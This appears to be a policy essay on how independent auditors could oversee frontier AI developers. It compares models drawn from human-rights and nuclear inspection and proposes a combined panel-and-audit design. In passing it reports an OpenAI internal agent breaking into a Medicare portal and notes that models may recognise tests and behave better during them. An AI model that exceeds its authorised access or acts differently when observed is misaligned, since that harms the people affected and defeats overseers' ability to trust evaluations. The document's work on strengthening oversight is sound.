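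A state that joins the protocol consents to visits in advance. Subcommittee members can then choose which prisons, police cells and psychiatric hospitals to enter, read records of how staff treat detainees, and interview people without guards present. The government can object to a particular visit only temporarily and for urgent reasons, such as a riot or a natural disaster. The CEDAW Committee, by contrast, has to ask permission for each visit, as it did in Poland.

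In return, the subcommittee sends its findings to the government in confidence. It publishes them if the government asks, and may publish them if the government has already released part of them. If a government refuses to cooperate or to improve conditions, the Committee against Torture can vote to publish the findings.

Confidentiality makes it easier for a government to let visitors into its cells, but prisoners' families may never learn what the visitors found. Refusals are more visible. In October 2022 the subcommittee publicly suspended a visit to Australia after New South Wales would not let it into the state's places of detention.

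The UN funding crisis has roughly halved the number of visits. A UN official said in June 2026 that the subcommittee had made four visits in 2025 instead of eight or nine, and that it had completed three in 2026 and hoped for two more. The protocol has 96 states parties (TB-Net, Amnesty International, ISHR, APT and IRCT, *Joint CSO statement*, 2026), so at four visits a year the subcommittee would take 24 years to visit each country once. The NGOs also point out that online work cannot make up for a lost visit. An auditor of AI developers would depend less on travel, because much of the evidence is logs and files.

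Arms-control inspectors, by contrast, mostly count. Under nuclear safeguards agreements, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency weigh it, take samples, install seals and cameras, and compare the results with the state's accounts. They also know how much missing material would matter, because the agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Counting AI models would not reveal a theft in the same way, because a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Computing power is easier to count, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes detecting large undeclared training runs by tracking how a company uses its chips, though it acknowledges that this is technically difficult.

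### What a government laboratory found

The UK government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which reports tests of whether three OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy without human help. The network's design had undergone a security review, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so no outsider could have run the same test on the public product.

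GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model that succeeded three times in four would manage 12 in a row only about 3 per cent of the time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026). The test was easier than a real attack because a setup error gave the model a head start and no security team was watching the network.

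A customer who gave the public version the same task might have got only a refusal. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyberattacks, which meant that an outsider had checked a threshold decision.

The test did not cover the promises that follow from that rating. Because it was run with the safeguards off, it could not show whether they would stop an attacker or whether OpenAI had put them in place on time. The institute also published its results after the public had started using GPT-6.2 Astra.

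### Reviewers whom companies invite

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have to let independent evaluators test their most capable models, including after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes, however, that the code excuses a company that cannot find qualified evaluators. This is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but the company does the searching, so it could avoid evaluation by not looking very hard.

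METR has gone further with Anthropic by reviewing the company's own risk reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. It agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of the models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own.

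METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR did not lose its access over this criticism, as Anthropic still gave it a private version of the August report.

Companies often fix problems during an audit, which can hide what the auditor first found. In March, Anthropic revised a report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model partway through METR's audit. METR (2026) kept its original findings visible by publishing a review of each version, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed.

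For its study of four companies' internal models, METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR published but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also stated that, except where it said otherwise, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions. This is a good compromise because readers who cannot see the hidden evidence still learn whether it would change the conclusions. The arrangement also gave METR the protection against interference that SaferAI had found missing from all twelve safety frameworks.

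The weakness is that METR sees only what a company invites it to see. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report and thought it should next time. METR later reviewed one section.

### Reviews of compliance

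METR asks whether a company's argument about risk is convincing. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose a narrower check of whether a company has done what it promised in its framework. They treat the framework's adequacy as a separate question, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

The reviewer can turn each promise into specific controls. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every model "before deployment". She could require a test plan that a named employee has approved, test results dated before the release, and a release decision that a manager signed after reading the results. She would then look for each item in the company's records.

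Homewood and colleagues describe a limited version of an outside review and a thorough one. In the limited version, an accounting firm reads documents on how the company plans to govern itself, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the thorough version, accountants work with technical specialists, examine operational and technical records every 12 months, and publish a summary. The company also delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. The limited version could do more harm than good, because the company could call either one an "independent review" in a press release.

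### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing*, led by the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Models with filters off, and some private documents | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
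| 2: moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of test logs, decision records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Years | Every model, system and decision | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

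AVERI's proposal treats level 1 as current best practice and includes METR's 2025 review among the first examples. It recommends level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels were not feasible in January 2026.

The proposal recommends auditing whole companies because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still be wrong about the company. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor who examined only the public version of ChatGPT would have missed the internal agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

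Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have promised to hire auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges implement an accord that the White House released in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that they are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who can be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's own firm sells AI audits and might gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound, because a company could keep its promise by hiring a firm that helped design its safeguards and asking that firm to examine very little.

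The table compares the main arrangements, apart from the accord.

| Arrangement | Who gets in | What they see | Who pays | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government researchers, by agreement | Models, sometimes with safeguards off | Taxpayers | Selected results, such as the December report |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators the company finds | The model and what they need to test it | Usually the company | At most a summary, while the AI Office gets more |
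| METR's reviews | METR, by invitation | Unredacted risk reports, and sometimes internal models | Mainly METR's donors | METR's conclusions, without the company's secrets |
| Compliance review | Accountants, specialists or both | Anything from organisation charts to technical records | The company | Anything from nothing to a detailed report |
| AVERI's proposed audits | Independent auditors, accredited above level 1 | More at each level | Undecided, but not the company at level 3 | A standardised report, with secrets removed |

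### Secrets, security, capture and scarce experts

Auditors could carry trade secrets from one developer to another. Companies considering a merger face the same problem and often use "clean teams", whose members can read the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where they could exploit them. An audit firm could likewise bar anyone who had seen one developer's training methods from advising that developer's rivals. This protects secrets fairly well, but the public still has to trust the auditor.

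Auditors can also create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. That figure appears to cover outside companies of every kind, so it is weak evidence about auditors in particular. A developer can reduce the risk by recording every file an auditor opens and splitting sensitive work between several people. Banks already let private reviewers examine their security, and those reviewers may find weaknesses before a thief does.

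Stopping a company from capturing its auditor is harder. Enron and Wirecard collapsed after auditors failed to expose accounting fraud, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Frontier AI has only about a dozen potential clients, so losing one could ruin a specialist firm. Even a nonprofit that takes no fees still needs the company to give it access. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

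An experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a partial remedy for biased audits. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Auditing AI developers takes more judgement than measuring pollution, so rechecking would be harder, but random assignment and a common fund would be easy to copy.

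Qualified people are also scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people evaluate frontier AI full-time at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. If a level 2 audit takes eight people four months, auditing twelve companies would take 384 person-months, or 32 people working all year, perhaps a tenth of that workforce. This is feasible, especially if accountants check the paperwork, but auditing every company at level 3 is not.

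More staff will not help if their methods are out of date. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An audit certificate should therefore name the versions it covers and expire when the company changes them substantially. A new model can make a test of dangerous abilities obsolete, but a finding about whether the company ran last year's test when it said it did would still be valid.

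### One combined design

A combined system could use CEDAW's public procedure to decide which issues matter and a confidential audit to establish what happened. It would need a standing panel that questions the companies, assigns the auditors and pays them from a common fund. Companies would pay into the fund in advance. They would also consent to access when they joined, as states do when they join the torture protocol. The table shows how the system would work for one company over a year.

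| Month | Step | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| January | The panel sends questions, including any that the company left unresolved last year | Yes |
| March | The company submits its annual report, with a numbered list of specific claims | Yes, with marked redactions |
| April | Outside groups submit shadow reports and declare their funders | Yes, but authors at risk can stay anonymous |
| May to September | The auditor checks claims that the panel selects | No |
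| October | The auditor publishes a certificate, and the panel questions the company at a hearing | Yes |
| November | The panel publishes findings and grades the company's actions and its information separately | Yes |

Suppose the company claims that it tested the released version of its model for help with biological weapons, before release and without safeguards. The auditor would:

1. Compare digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from the weights, to see whether the tested and released versions match.
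2. Read the logs to find out when the tests ran and whether the company left any results out.
3. Repeat a sample of the tests.
4. Interview the testers without their managers present.

If the fingerprints differ because the company trained the model for another week after testing it, the claim is false, even if the extra training was harmless. The company could correct the claim to say it tested a version one week older, and the auditor could certify that. The certificate would show both the original and corrected claims, and the panel could ask at the hearing why nobody repeated the tests.

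The auditor would give each claim one of four verdicts: true, false, not established, or access refused. She would also state whether any evidence she had to withhold would change a reader's view. If she found a serious danger and the company did nothing about it, the panel could vote to publish the finding, as the Committee against Torture can.

The panel would pick some claims because a shadow report disputed them and others at random. Suppose a company makes 40 claims, four of which are false, and the auditor checks ten at random. The chance that she picks at least one false claim is

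$$1 - \frac{30 \times 29 \times 28 \times 27}{40 \times 39 \times 38 \times 37} \approx 0.70.$$

If only one claim were false, the chance of finding it would be 25 per cent. Random checks therefore work better against habitual exaggeration than against a single well-chosen lie, which a whistleblower or a shadow report is more likely to expose.

Auditing twelve companies would cost at least $12 million a year at AVERI's rough price for a level 2 audit. By comparison, the UK AI Security Institute alone receives £66 million.

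### Which earlier failures it would fix

| Earlier failure | Would the design fix it? |
|---|---|
| No company has to answer a scorecard or a watchdog's complaint | Mostly. The panel would raise the best points in public, but the company could still avoid a question |
| The Dutch hearing left two conflicting figures unexplained | Yes, for similar disputes about a company, if its records contain the answer |
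| OpenAI relied on private evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy | Partly. An auditor could read the evidence, but OpenAI had no definitive way to measure autonomy |
| Models may recognise tests and behave better during them | Partly. An auditor could compare the tests with records of ordinary use |
| Developers publish system cards late | No. The panel would record the delay but could not stop the release |
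| OpenAI waited 29 days to report the Medicare breach | No. An annual audit is too slow, so companies also need a short legal deadline for reporting incidents |
| Developers set different thresholds and rewrite them | No. An auditor can certify only that a company followed its own text |
| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, citing competition | No. The panel could question the reasons but could not restrain the company's rivals |

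The design also depends on companies taking part. If a developer refused, the panel could still review its public record, but an auditor couldn't certify anything about its internal conduct. A company that joined voluntarily could also leave after a bad year. In the EU, the European Commission could close part of this gap by using its existing power to order an evaluation.
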